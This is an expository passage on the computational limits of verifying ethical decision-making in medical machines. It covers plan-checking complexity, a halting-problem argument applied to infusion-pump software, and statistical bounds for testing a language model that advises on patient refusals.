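When checking a plan is a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample can quickly confirm that the plan is impermissible, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Suppose a plan includes two sedating medicines, and either one alone would leave the patient too drowsy to walk safely. Leaving out only one does not prevent the harm, so a checker that tested one omission at a time would wrongly approve the plan. It has to test combinations of omissions, and a plan of 10 actions has 1,024 of these, while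 a plan of 40 has about a trillion.

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long. It is probably harder still, because even a counterexample may be too long to check quickly. For utilitarianism, a counterexample is a better plan, which may have an enormous number of steps.

Some principles take less computation to check partly because they leave things out. Deontology, in this form, ignores consequences. The do-no-harm principle always permits a plan that does nothing, so a reminder robot could satisfy it by never reminding anyone. Asimov's first law also forbids harm through inaction, but the checker then has to search for other plans.

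The results also depend on how one turns an ethical theory into a computational problem. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, contrasts the 2020 journal version of these results with a 2005 analysis in which C. J. Reynolds found that both deontology and consequentialism can take exponential time.

Predicting what a plan will do can be just as hard. Stenseke reports that no known method quickly calculates exact probabilities for every network of causes and effects, and that even approximating them is hard in general. The calculation is much easier when the causes form a simple chain. A builder can therefore keep the model simple, but may then leave out a real connection, such as an interaction between two drugs.

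Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right for a machine that must find the best plan in every situation, but few medical machines need to do that. The results are for the worst case, and short plans take little computation to judge under any of the principles. A robot that plans four steps ahead and replans after each step has only 1,296 sequences to compare each time.

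A machine can also save work by storing its answers. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this with simple programs that repeatedly faced ten simulated situations. One program compared the results of all the available actions every time. Another compared them once for each situation and stored the best action as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the program with stored rules used a twentieth of the computing resources. The threshold rule saves the machine even more work, since people work out all 18 answers beforehand and the machine only has to look them up.

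### The halting problem

No computer can answer certain questions about programs in every case, however much time it has. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use this fact to argue that a machine cannot always act morally, even when it has all the information and one choice is clearly right.

In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch and handed over all the code. A robot has to decide whether to release her. It should let her go if the software would never send a train onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody if some input would make it do so. In a medical equivalent, a machine would have to approve the software for an infusion pump, which is safe only if no input makes it give an overdose.

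The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. No program can answer this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Someone could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the code of any program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
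3. Now run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have answered no, so H was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have answered yes, so H was wrong again.
4. H therefore cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then connect this to the switch. In terms of the pump, for any program B and any input to B, one can write pump software that measures the length of its own input, n, runs B for n steps, and gives an overdose only if B has stopped by then. Each run of this software is short, and some input triggers an overdose if, and only if, B eventually stops. A machine that could always recognise safe pump software, even when the software is guaranteed to finish quickly, could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

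The argument is valid, but it doesn't apply to a machine with a finite menu, a finite set of scores and a bounded program. The argument depends on inputs of unlimited length, because B might stop only after a billion steps, and only an input at least that long would trigger the overdose. The threshold rule has 18 possible inputs. If the program always finishes within 1,000 steps, a checker can run it on all 18 and see every answer in at most 18,000 steps.

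The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every possible program, including programs written to deceive the checker. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms can settle the question for some programs, such as those without certain kinds of loop. They recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no general method can find one for every safe program.

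A hospital that required such proofs would reject some safe software because its makers could not prove it safe. In the original example, the same policy would keep an innocent engineer in custody, but rejecting some safe infusion pump software seems acceptable.

### Testing a language model

A language model that reads ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, most of them nonsense. The model also has no explicit rule that a checker could examine instead.

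Dennis and Fisher (2024) write that current methods may be unable to formally verify systems that learn their ethics purely from data. These methods do work for systems that learn explicit rules, as GenEth does. Researchers can also prove narrow properties of some neural networks, for example that very small changes to the input numbers will not change the answer. The property that matters here is much harder to state because nobody knows how to define "a considered refusal" in terms of those numbers.

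Testing can set an upper limit on how often the model fails. If it fails in a proportion p of cases, its chance of passing all n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a model passes all 300, the builder can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the model would have to pass about 3,000 cases without a failure.

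A failure rate of 1% may still be too high. A system that advised on 10,000 refusals a year could give the wrong advice 100 times.

The limit also assumes that the builder chose the model before seeing the test results. A formula from learning theory, which Stenseke sets out, shows what happens otherwise:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ)

Here n is the number of cases needed, ε is the highest acceptable failure rate, δ is the acceptable risk of being misled, and |H| is the number of candidate systems. For a single system, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the formula gives 100 × ln(20), or 300 cases. If the builder tries 1,000 versions of a prompt and keeps one that passes every case, the formula gives 100 × ln(20,000), or about 990 cases.

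The cases must also be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 answers, but models rarely change their answers between runs, so the test gives little more evidence than running each case once. Passing all 30 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for cases like those in the test. If 2% of the test cases are refusals by competent patients, a test of 300 cases includes about six of them, and a model that passed all six could still get 39% of such cases wrong. Early versions of METHAD had trouble with this group. A builder should therefore test each important kind of case separately, with enough cases of each.

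Testers can count failures only in cases where they know the right answer. In disputed cases, they can still check that making the threatened harm worse never changes the model's advice from trying again to accepting the refusal.

A builder can combine a test with a proof by using the model only to score cases and a verified rule to choose the action. Testers count a failure whenever the model's scores lead to a different action than a clinician's scores would. If there are no failures in 300 cases, the 1% limit applies to the system's actions, because the rule adds no errors of its own. But the clinicians may be wrong too, as they were when they misjudged six of the 14 patients who lacked capacity.

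The builder has to repeat the test when the model changes, and should keep checking it against real patients. The monthly reviews planned for the third phase of the Utah pilot would allow this. Reviewing 5% of 6,000 renewals would provide 300 cases. If the state required the company to choose them at random, they would represent the patients the system serves.
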